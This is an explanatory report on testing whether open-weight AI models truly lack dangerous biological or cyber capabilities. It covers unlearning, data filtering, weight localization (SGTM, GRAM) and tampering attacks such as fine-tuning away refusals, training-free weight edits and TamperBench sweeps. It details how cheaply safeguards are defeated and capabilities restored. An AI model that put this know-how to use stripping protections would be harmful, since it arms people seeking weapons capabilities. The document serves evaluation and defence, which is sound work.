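A result of zero or less means the published model gives no advantage on that measure. Henderson and colleagues tried the first measure on a very small language model. They trained it to recognise people's professions from their biographies while making it hard to adapt for identifying gender. After an attacker's fine-tuning, the protected model was about as bad at identifying gender as one that had started from random weights.

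A random network is a poor reference for a large modern model. It has no grammar or arithmetic, let alone general biology, so almost any useful model would give an attacker an advantage over it. A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same general education and missed only the dangerous part. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used such a model and called it an "oracle". (In their terminology, confusingly, the "reference model" is the one that has the unwanted capability.)

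An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why testers have to attack both models rather than compare their answers. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, picked up Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model's weights had retained something from its Korean training that comparing outputs could not detect.

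The candidate's head start is R(M₀) − R(M), where R(M) is the cost of recovering the capability in the candidate and R(M₀) is the cost of teaching the same capability to the reference model. Suppose that teaching the reference model costs $40,000. If recovering the capability in the candidate costs $38,000, releasing the candidate saves an attacker $2,000, which is probably within the error of the estimate. If recovery costs $300, the release saves an attacker $39,700, and the developer has hidden the capability rather than kept it out.

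Some published measures resemble recovery cost but cannot stand in for it. For example, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) estimates how much computing an ordinary model would need to reach the filtered model's poor level in the unwanted subject. That estimate describes how far behind the filtered model is at release, but an attacker might still close a very large gap quickly.

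### When "no head start" gives little protection

A strong general model may learn the missing material so cheaply that comparing it with a reference model offers no reassurance. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without any viral proteins, so these models are in effect their own reference models, and their head start is zero by definition. Yet the researchers restored the lost performance of even the largest model, which has 3 billion weights, for less than $80 of chip time. They estimated that reversing the same kind of filtering in an earlier language model would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable data.

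Ratios can mislead in the same way. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports how much fine-tuning text a model needs to recover a capability, as a multiple of what a model with filtered training data needs. It uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The best-protected model, with about a billion weights, needed 20 times as much text as the filtered one, so a model can be made harder to teach than one that merely missed the material. But 20 times as much was only 2.09 million tokens. One such training run would cost about four cents, using the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token and the chip prices used by Maiwald and colleagues. Training a larger model would cost more, and both experiments measured how well a model predicts specialist text rather than whether it can help anyone cause harm. They still show that a standard needs an absolute budget as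 well as a comparison.

The attacker may not have to train anything. Casper and colleagues describe a language model that had learned very little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. For that kind of question, recovering the capability took roughly as much effort as finding the right document. Nobody seems to have tested whether a large model that lacks background knowledge of a subject can find and use such documents as well as one that has it. Human experts search better than novices, so missing knowledge may still hold a model back on longer tasks.

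The claim of "no head start" also holds only if the attacker could obtain a model similar to the reference model. If the candidate is much better at reasoning and programming than any other downloadable model, the attacker has no equally strong alternative to teach. Releasing the candidate then helps the attacker through its general ability, even though it contains nothing about the dangerous subject. The comparison therefore resembles a marginal-risk argument and depends on what other developers have already released.

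The comparison is still worth making. A candidate with a much lower recovery cost than its reference model probably retains the capability in some form, and testers should suspect that a cheaper attack exists. However, building an exact reference model means paying for a second pretraining run. A developer could instead compare smaller versions of both models, or use an older model of similar general strength as the reference, but either substitute would weaken the inference.

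### One model under three budgets

An invented case shows how much depends on B. A developer wants to publish a model with 100 billion weights and has built a reference model that was never trained on the relevant material. The biology test has a threshold of 64 out of 100, as in the earlier example. Chip time costs $4 an hour.

| Attack budget | How the attacker spends it | Candidate's best score | Reference model's best score | Capability |
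|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 250 chip-hours, public data, one person's spare time | 44 | 43 | Below threshold |
| $100,000, all on computing | 25,000 chip-hours, public data | 57 | 56 | Below threshold |
| $100,000, divided | 10,000 chip-hours, and $60,000 for specialists to write training examples | 67 | 66 | Present |
| $5 million | 500,000 chip-hours, and $3 million for engineers and specialists | 85 | 84 | Present |

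The model passes against an attacker with a budget of $1,000 but fails against one with $100,000, because the definition covers every attack the budget can buy and one of them reached 67. Testers who spent the full $100,000 on computing would have passed the model by mistake. The model also clearly fails at $5 million. The known recovery cost is $100,000, but the true cost could be lower, since nobody tested a budget between $1,000 and $100,000.

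The candidate scores almost the same as the reference model throughout, so it gives an attacker little advantage over using the reference. The candidate still fails an absence standard with a budget of $100,000. The similarity would matter under a marginal-risk rule if a model like the reference were already available to download.

The smallest budget, $1,000, still pays for training on about 500 million tokens in this case. The filtered language model studied by Maiwald and colleagues needed up to 305 million to recover the capability, at a price they put at $50. That model had only 6.9 billion weights, and a larger one may need more. A test limited to $1,000 does not cover small companies, criminal groups or well-funded hobbyists. It might suit a harm that only isolated amateurs would attempt, provided that nobody with more resources would restore the capability and share it.

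The argument for assuming a budget well below $5 million is that an attacker with that much money has other options, such as hiring specialists directly. If the attacker would succeed without the model, withholding it from everyone else achieves little. But specialists can refuse or report the plan, and the attacker has to pay them again for every new project, whereas a model whose dangerous capabilities have been restored can be copied for free. For pandemic-scale harms, the larger budget seems easier to defend, even though many useful models would fail the test.

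Whatever figure a standard sets, the developer should report results above and below it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, point out that the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the weights. They applied six defences to four open-weight models and continued the same attack for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks also damaged the model's general ability.

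These defences protected refusals rather than keeping knowledge out of the model, so the finding does not apply directly to missing capabilities, but the point about budgets does. Zloczower and colleagues note, from earlier work on attacks against machine learning, that few attackers can make 100 attempts but not 1,000. If a model scores 40 at the official budget and 42 at ten times that budget, the exact budget hardly matters. If it scores 60 and then 80, the pass depends on a guess about attackers' budgets.

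### Software, safes and opioids

Other fields already pay people to defeat a product before it reaches customers, and they have had to define the attacker too.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Under its evaluation manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, evaluators score an attack on the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the product, their opportunity to reach it and the equipment they need. The total score places the attack on a scale from basic to beyond high. To be certified against a given level of attacker, a product must resist attacks up to that level.

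The points allow one resource to substitute for another, so a quick attack by experts can rate the same as a slow one by less skilled people. A standard for weights needs something similar, because an attacker with better data can get by with less computing power. But two of the five factors offer almost no protection once the weights are public, because the attacker already has the whole model and can work on it in private for as long as they like. The standard would also have to rate training data and access to other models separately.

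UL, the American product-testing company, rates safes under its standard UL 687. A TL-15 safe has to resist testers with common hand and power tools for 15 minutes, counting only the time they spend working on it. TL-30 doubles the time and allows more tools, and the TRTL ratings add cutting torches. Each rating specifies which tools a safe resisted and for how long, rather than certifying that it is secure in general. A model could have a similar rating that specifies the computing power, data and skill of the attackers it withstood.

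The time ratings used for safes do not apply to models. Fifteen minutes of resistance is valuable if an alarm has gone off and the police are on their way, but nobody interrupts a person who is training a model on their own hardware. A burglar also has to start again on each safe, while someone who restores a model's capability can upload the result for others to use without repeating the work.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products that customers take home, so its case is closer to open weights. Its 2015 guidance, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids — Evaluation and Labeling*, covers painkillers designed to be harder to misuse. Manufacturers first have laboratories try to defeat the design, using simple and sophisticated methods. They then study how the body absorbs the altered drug and how appealing experienced recreational users find it. After the drug goes on sale, further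 studies check whether abuse has fallen. The FDA says that "abuse-deterrent" does not mean abuse-proof, and it expects manufacturers to compare their drug with other products.

Two parts of this approach would suit AI models. The FDA separates evidence that a product can be defeated in a laboratory from evidence of real-world harm, and it keeps collecting evidence after approval. The comparators differ, since a protected drug is usually compared with one that lacks the protection, whereas a reference model shows what complete ignorance of a subject would look like. The remedies differ more. A regulator can change a drug's label or press the manufacturer to stop selling it. If monitoring showed that a standard had set its attack budget too low for an AI model, the regulator could raise the budget for the next model, but people would keep their copies of the one already released.

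## Training a model so that the capability is missing

A developer can try to remove a capability from a finished model or try to prevent the model from learning it. Removal costs far less because it starts from an existing model, and researchers concentrated on it for years, but it has held up badly under attack. Keeping the relevant material out of the pretraining data has worked better, though the evidence comes from fairly small models and from subjects that consist largely of facts.

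### Removing knowledge after pretraining

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model and keep the rest. Much of the research targets the same set of multiple-choice questions, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote the questions about material that is close to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but not itself hazardous. An unlearning method succeeds if the model's score on these questions falls and its scores on general tests don't change.

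The same paper introduced a method called RMU. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. RMU adjusts the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces disturbed activations in a few layers, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU takes little compute because it changes the weights of only one layer. But this leaves nearly all of the original weights unchanged, including most of those that held the knowledge.

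*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes a good way to check whether the knowledge has gone. Most of its attacks did not change the weights, so any knowledge they recovered must have already been in the model. When the researchers did fine-tune, they mainly used small or unrelated datasets to avoid teaching the model anything dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues cite this and other studies as evidence that clever prompts or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore an "unlearned" capability at negligible cost. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues applied RMU to a small model trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on a mixture that was half biology. After 50 steps, which included 13 million tokens of biology, the model predicted biology text as well as a model that had never unlearned anything.

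Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented a method called TAR, which trains the model against a simulated attacker, and claimed that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that two other research groups later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments because they considered it too resource-intensive and delicate.

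O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to the ones it would normally produce. They also tested a version that adds an adversary inside the model during training. Both methods worked well as long as nobody changed the weights. But the protection quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no attempt to teach them about biological threats. A business that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

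The usual explanation is that post-training changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves that knowledge intact. One possible way to avoid this is to train a new network to imitate the outputs of a model that has undergone unlearning, as in the English and Korean experiment described earlier. The new network never reads the unwanted text. However, O'Brien and colleagues note that this work used only models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps.

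### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design but differed in what the researchers had removed from the text. The researchers wanted to keep out the sort of knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 scientific papers and then checked for relevance to biological risk. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage, which takes almost no computing because it is a simple text search. In the second stage, a small language model trained as a classifier reads each remaining document in chunks, and the filter discards the document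 if any chunk scores above a cut-off. The researchers' labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so they also had a model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other kinds of text. Together, the two stages used less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model.

The blocklist alone flagged 98% of the documents it should have, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The "strong" filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final, more scientific phase of training. The "weak" filter differed only in that final phase, where the classifier put back nearly half of the flagged documents.

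| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without the easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, rating each answer without seeing the others | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

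Random guessing scores 25% on the biology tests. The first row is hard to interpret because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, more than either filtered model scored. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a harder version in which the model has to judge each answer by itself. The strongly filtered model did no better than chance on that version, but it stayed about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version, either because it had picked up some of the knowledge or because it could still exploit patterns in the answers. If passing meant scoring below 30%, it would pass the harder version and fail the multiple-choice one.

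Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the average of the general tests by about half a point, while the model trained with the weak filter scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one. But the unfiltered model also had fairly little dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained it only until it scored 50% on the public WMDP test, and on the hardest version its answers were right not much more often than guesses would be.

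O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had collected as examples of the unwanted knowledge. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of recovering the capability in this language model at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues say the model resisted up to 305 million tokens, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million as the amount that recovery takes. The difference hardly matters for a release decision, because on either reading nobody has shown that the model would withstand a $500 attack.

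O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attack was small in absolute terms, but they expect obtaining good training data to be the real obstacle for attackers. The WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on something similar. This seems too optimistic, because according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the $200,000 paid for the questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers an attacker would train on came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Choosing them takes some expertise, but much less than writing thousands of exam questions. The argument that data is an obstacle is stronger for unpublished knowledge.

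Leaving information out of a model's training data also gives little protection if someone later supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues made a test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave it to the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking lowered their scores, because it interferes with any use of the subject matter, whether the model learned it in training or was given it in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

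This result is less damaging than it may sound. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the test measures reading comprehension. They also point out that a person who has found the right document could read it without the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on false biology, reasoning that an attacker would first have to correct the errors. The method failed and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology taught them to recognise plausible answers.

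### Routing knowledge into removable weights

A filter relies on imperfect labels, so a strict one discards useful text and a lenient one lets through documents that can teach the model the unwanted subject. Localization is another way to handle labeling mistakes. The developer trains on all the data but steers what the model learns about the unwanted subject into a small set of weights, then deletes those weights before release.

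The idea appeared in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which tested it on virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. The version that Shilov and colleagues developed, Selective Gradient Masking or SGTM, works as follows:

1. Before training, reserve a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, these included 64 of the 4,096 neurons in one part of each layer.
2. When the model reads text labelled as belonging to that subject, let it use all of its weights to predict the next token, but update only the reserved ones.
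3. When it reads text that is confidently labelled as general, set the reserved weights to zero for the moment, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
4. Train normally on text whose label is uncertain.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero for good.

The second step is the masked update. Suppose that r stands for the general weights, d for the reserved ones, and η for the size of each training step. The gradients g_r and g_d give the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's error. An ordinary step changes both sets of weights:

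r ← r − η·g_r and d ← d − η·g_d

For text on the unwanted subject, SGTM replaces g_r with zero, so r stays as it was.

An invented model with two weights, r and d, illustrates the effect. Its output is r + d, and the correct output for a virology example is 1. Training minimises half the squared error, so the gradient for each weight is the output minus 1. r starts at 0.40 and d at 0.10, and the learning rate η is 0.2.

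| Stage | r | d | Output | Output after deleting d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One ordinary step | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| One masked step | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| End of ordinary training | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| End of masked training | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Both kinds of training reach the right answer, but after ordinary training, deleting d leaves half of the improvement in r. After masked training, deleting d returns the model to where it would have been if it had never seen the example. The output is still above zero, because r already contributed 0.40 from other things the model had learned. In a real model, that remainder is general knowledge that happens to help with virology, and masking cannot remove it.

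Labelling errors do less damage under SGTM than under filtering. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those weights, even though the training method doesn't force it to. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under a million Spanish tokens.

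A more realistic test used SGTM to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. The model ended up worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter discarded only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and earth science. But it kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the model trained with the stricter filter. SGTM reduced general performance by as much as cutting the training compute by 5% or 6% would.

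SGTM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. It took 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the SGTM model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The strictly filtered model also took 92 million, the other filtered model took 85 million, and the RMU model took only 13 million. Even so, training a model of this size on 92 million tokens costs well under a dollar at the chip prices used earlier. The experiment can be used to rank the methods, but none of these models would withstand an attack with a serious budget.

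*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applied localization to larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. The general weights are always active. During training on virology text, the virology modules also switch on and always learn from the text, while the general weights learn from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). During training on general text, a random module occasionally switches on, so that the rest of the model works equally well with or without it.

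GRAM was tested on a model with 800 million weights, trained on web pages, code and scientific papers, plus small amounts of text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and some code in Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a specialised or private body of code. The results are given as the fraction of its training that an ordinary model had completed when it predicted the same text equally well, so a ratio of 1 means that nothing has been lost. GRAM came close to matching filtering, both in what the model kept and in what it lost, and one training run could replace the five that filtering would have needed for five different combinations of subjects.

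When the researchers removed half the labels, GRAM's ratio on the deleted subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary scientific English, which the model can still do, so the ratio can seem high even for a subject the model is supposed to have lost.

The evidence that GRAM prevents an attacker from recovering the capability is weaker. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the deleted subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method called MaxEnt lost most of its effect. But a single pass over that much text costs about five cents of chip time, even for their largest, 5-billion-weight model. They say the test models a limited adversary, and they expect a larger attack to recover part of the capability, as it would from a model trained on filtered data.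 A developer who relied on GRAM to meet an absence standard would have to repeat the test with a budget thousands of times larger.

Localization also creates a risk that filtering avoids, because the developer ends up with a working copy of the dangerous part. Roland and colleagues restored a capability to full strength by gradually turning its module up from zero to one, with no effect on general performance. This is convenient for a company that wants to offer virology capabilities to vetted laboratories. But anyone who stole the module and attached it to the published weights could recover the capability with little work beyond the theft. A developer that plans an open release could destroy the module, but it would then lose the more capable version.

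### Specialist facts and general skill

All of these methods assume that a developer can remove dangerous capabilities while keeping useful ones. This is most plausible for specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them takes away most of a model's opportunity to learn it. The same approach has had disappointing results for broad tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can learn from almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

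*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the clearest evidence that a model can be trained to lack one subject and still know neighbouring ones. The researchers wanted models that knew biology but no medicine, which is close to what a developer would want for pathogens. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, because a mostly harmless page may contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject, and because models can learn from fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored at about chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or the humanities.

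Even in biology, though, removing a subject from the training data may weaken a model's abilities unevenly. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of their protein models, average performance on viruses fell, but mostly because of one family, the retroviruses. For two other families, the filtered model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one. If a standard is meant to guard against a threat from one of the unaffected families, a lower average offers no reassurance, so testers would need a separate score for each kind of agent.

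Biological capability also includes skills such as troubleshooting a failed experiment, which takes reasoning about causes as well as knowledge of the field. WMDP mostly tests recall, and the localization experiments measure how well a model predicts text. The evidence for separability is therefore good for recall but much weaker for the help that would matter most to a novice in a laboratory.

Offensive cybersecurity is a harder case because, as Casper and colleagues noted, it is closely intertwined with useful skills. Someone breaking into a system has to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it, write a program that exploits the mistake and try again when that fails. Ordinary programmers routinely do the same things for a different purpose. A developer could delete every article on hacking from the training data and still have a model that is good at all of these tasks.

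Cybersecurity was one of the subjects GRAM could remove, and the removal worked by Roland and colleagues' measure. But their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they tested how well the model predicted such papers. The general part of the model still learned from a large body of ordinary code. The result therefore shows that a model can lose the literature on computer security, but not that it can lose the ability to find a flaw in a program. Roland and colleagues list overlapping capabilities as a limitation and say that clean separation may be impossible with any method.

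Current training methods make this worse because models also learn by practice, as Beam did during fine-tuning, and a filter acts only on documents. A model that practises fixing software will get better at finding bugs without reading anything about attacks. To prevent that, the developer would have to limit the practice, which would make the model a worse programming assistant to sell and less useful to defenders.

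Some cyber knowledge, such as the details of known flaws in particular products, looks separable, but it is also the knowledge an attacker can most easily look up and paste into a prompt. An absence standard therefore looks feasible for some biological threats, where facts are a large part of the difficulty. For cyber operations, it would probably exclude any model that is very good at programming.

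### Larger models and better reasoning

Several results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the largest token-filtered model was only as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both gaps widened with size. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern for filtering and for GRAM across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. In the protein models, restoring performance also took between 30 and 80 times as much computing at 3 billion weights as at 150 million.

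These measures are relative to an unfiltered model, however, and an absolute threshold does not depend on what that model would have scored. Roland and colleagues note that their larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones, even as they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. If this continues, a large enough filtered model could cross a fixed threshold without having read any of the removed material.

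Models trained without viral proteins evidently still learned something about viruses from other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues compared how well their smallest and largest models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Growing from 8 million to 3 billion weights improved the filtered models, which had trained on no viral proteins, by 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models (plausible range 13% to 60%). Some of this improvement may come from non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, which this version of the filter left in.

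It is less clear whether a strong reasoner could work out what the developer removed. Casper and colleagues list as open problems when models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data, how much data this takes, and how this changes with scale. There are reasons to expect limits in biology, where much laboratory knowledge records what happened to work and could not be deduced from first principles. A reasoning model without those facts would need to run experiments or find someone else's results, but it might need far fewer experiments than a weaker model and could learn more from each document it found. The limit is even weaker in cybersecurity, because a model with a computer can run the experiments itself in seconds.

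The models in *Deep Ignorance* are much smaller than the largest models. Beam has more than 70 times as many weights and was trained on more than 40 times as much text. The *Deep Ignorance* models had also not been through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation that GRAM creates. They have verified their trends only in models of up to 5 billion weights, and describe the work as preliminary and not in use in Anthropic's production models. Shilov and colleagues note that they used a simpler design than the now common mixture-of-experts models, in which different parts of the network handle different tokens. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes using mixture-of-experts models, with hazardous knowledge moved into experts that a developer can remove.

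Large developers filter their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed leading companies' public statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Without a matching model trained on unfiltered data for comparison, outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's weakness in a subject is due to the filter.

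The same gap exists for specialised biology models that are already public. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues report that another group later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved several of its dual-use capabilities. Nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 with those genomes included from the start, so it isn't known how much of what the filter had prevented was recovered by the attack.

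## Running the attack test

Once a developer believes that a model lacks a dangerous capability, skilled people have to spend the attack budget trying to restore it. Nobody has published a complete procedure for this, but several teams have carried out parts of one. OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss are the fullest public example.

### Why prompts are not enough

Most safety testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this is too weak. Someone who has the weights can tamper with the model as well as prompt it, and nobody can try every prompt, since there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour found with prompts is therefore only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave.

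To see how much testing with prompts alone misses, Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress what Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew about the WMDP biology questions. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal activations. The table shows WMDP biology scores for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods. ELM is another unlearning method. Guessing would score about 25%.

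| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Testers who used only prompts would have found that the model scored barely above chance after circuit breaking, but tampering restored its score to within a few points of the original model's. Fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. TAR held up best, but it left the model too weak to be of much use to an attacker. The TAR model scored 12% on a test of conversational answers, against 78% for the original.

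Tampering took less computing than the best prompt attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more capability. Che and colleagues therefore recommend tampering tests for closed models too, as a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might achieve. They compare this margin of safety to designing a building for several times its expected load. Developers have not always run such tests even on open-weight models. Meta reportedly ran none before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

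### The order of the test

A full test of a release candidate would go through seven steps.

1. Freeze the candidate. Further training could change the result, so testers need the exact weights that the developer plans to publish. Wallace and colleagues attacked a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, and they warn that their figures are not exactly comparable with those in OpenAI's model card, which used the released version.
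2. Remove the refusals. A model that declines to answer can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answer.
3. Train the model for the capability. An attacker may be able to teach it something it never learned, or bring back something the developer tried to remove.
4. Add tools and search. A model with a web browser can look up facts that the developer kept out of its training data, and one with a command terminal can try out its ideas.
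5. Vary the settings. The strength of an attack depends on choices such as the size of each training step and the mix of examples. With poor choices, a fragile model can look robust.
6. Keep the strongest result. The standard covers every attack within the budget, so one success outweighs any number of failures.
7. Compare that result with the threshold, which determines whether the model passes, and with reference models.

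Testers should report the scores after the second and third steps separately. If the score jumps when testers remove the refusals, the model already had the ability and the refusals were hiding it. A jump during training is harder to interpret, so the last step needs a reference model.

A developer might also need a lower threshold for an open-weight model than for a closed one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that the developer of an open-weight model should treat lower scores as a warning, because a closed model's safeguards and access controls reduce the risk.

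### Removing refusals and measuring the safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) offer a simple measure of what the second step uncovers. It estimates how often a model would give an accurate answer to a dangerous request. Asking real questions about weapons and publishing the correct answers would itself be dangerous, so the team multiplied the model's accuracy on WMDP, whose questions models rarely refuse, by its compliance rate on a new set of openly dangerous requests, published without answers.

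They call the product "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between the product after the refusals are gone and the product before. In the Llama 3 family, the largest model answered about 85% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. With these limits as round figures, the calculation for the largest model is:

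- Before removal: 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.04
- After removal: 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81
- Safety gap: 0.81 − 0.04 = 0.77

Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, so nearly all of the gap comes from compliance. The smallest Llama, with an accuracy of about 55%, would have a gap of 0.50 on the same assumptions. Larger models have a wider gap because they answer more accurately once they stop refusing.

For an absence standard, the important figure is the 0.81, because a model that its developer never trained to refuse would have a safety gap of about zero and be just as dangerous. The score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, so a model that guessed at random on the four-option questions and complied with 95% of requests would still get 0.24. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different sets of questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure will overstate the danger if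 models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

Their results also show why testers should remove refusals in more than one way. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples removed refusals, but typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse. Another method, which edits the weights without training, left the quality of the answers almost unchanged. Multiple-choice scores did not clearly show the damage from fine-tuning, so a team that only fine-tuned could harm the model and mistake the harm for a lack of ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise recommends testing with training-free attacks as well as fine-tuning, because attackers will probably start with the methods that need the fewest resources.

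### Searching for the strongest attack

TamperBench, the test suite that Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026, is the most systematic attempt at the fifth and sixth steps. They attacked 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion weights and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Some attacks used openly harmful examples. Others used harmless data, which can weaken refusals by accident, and one changed the model's internal activations while it ran.

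A grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each attack on each model, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result that left the model's general ability largely intact. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against them. In a smaller set of trials, a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, so larger size did not seem to protect a model.

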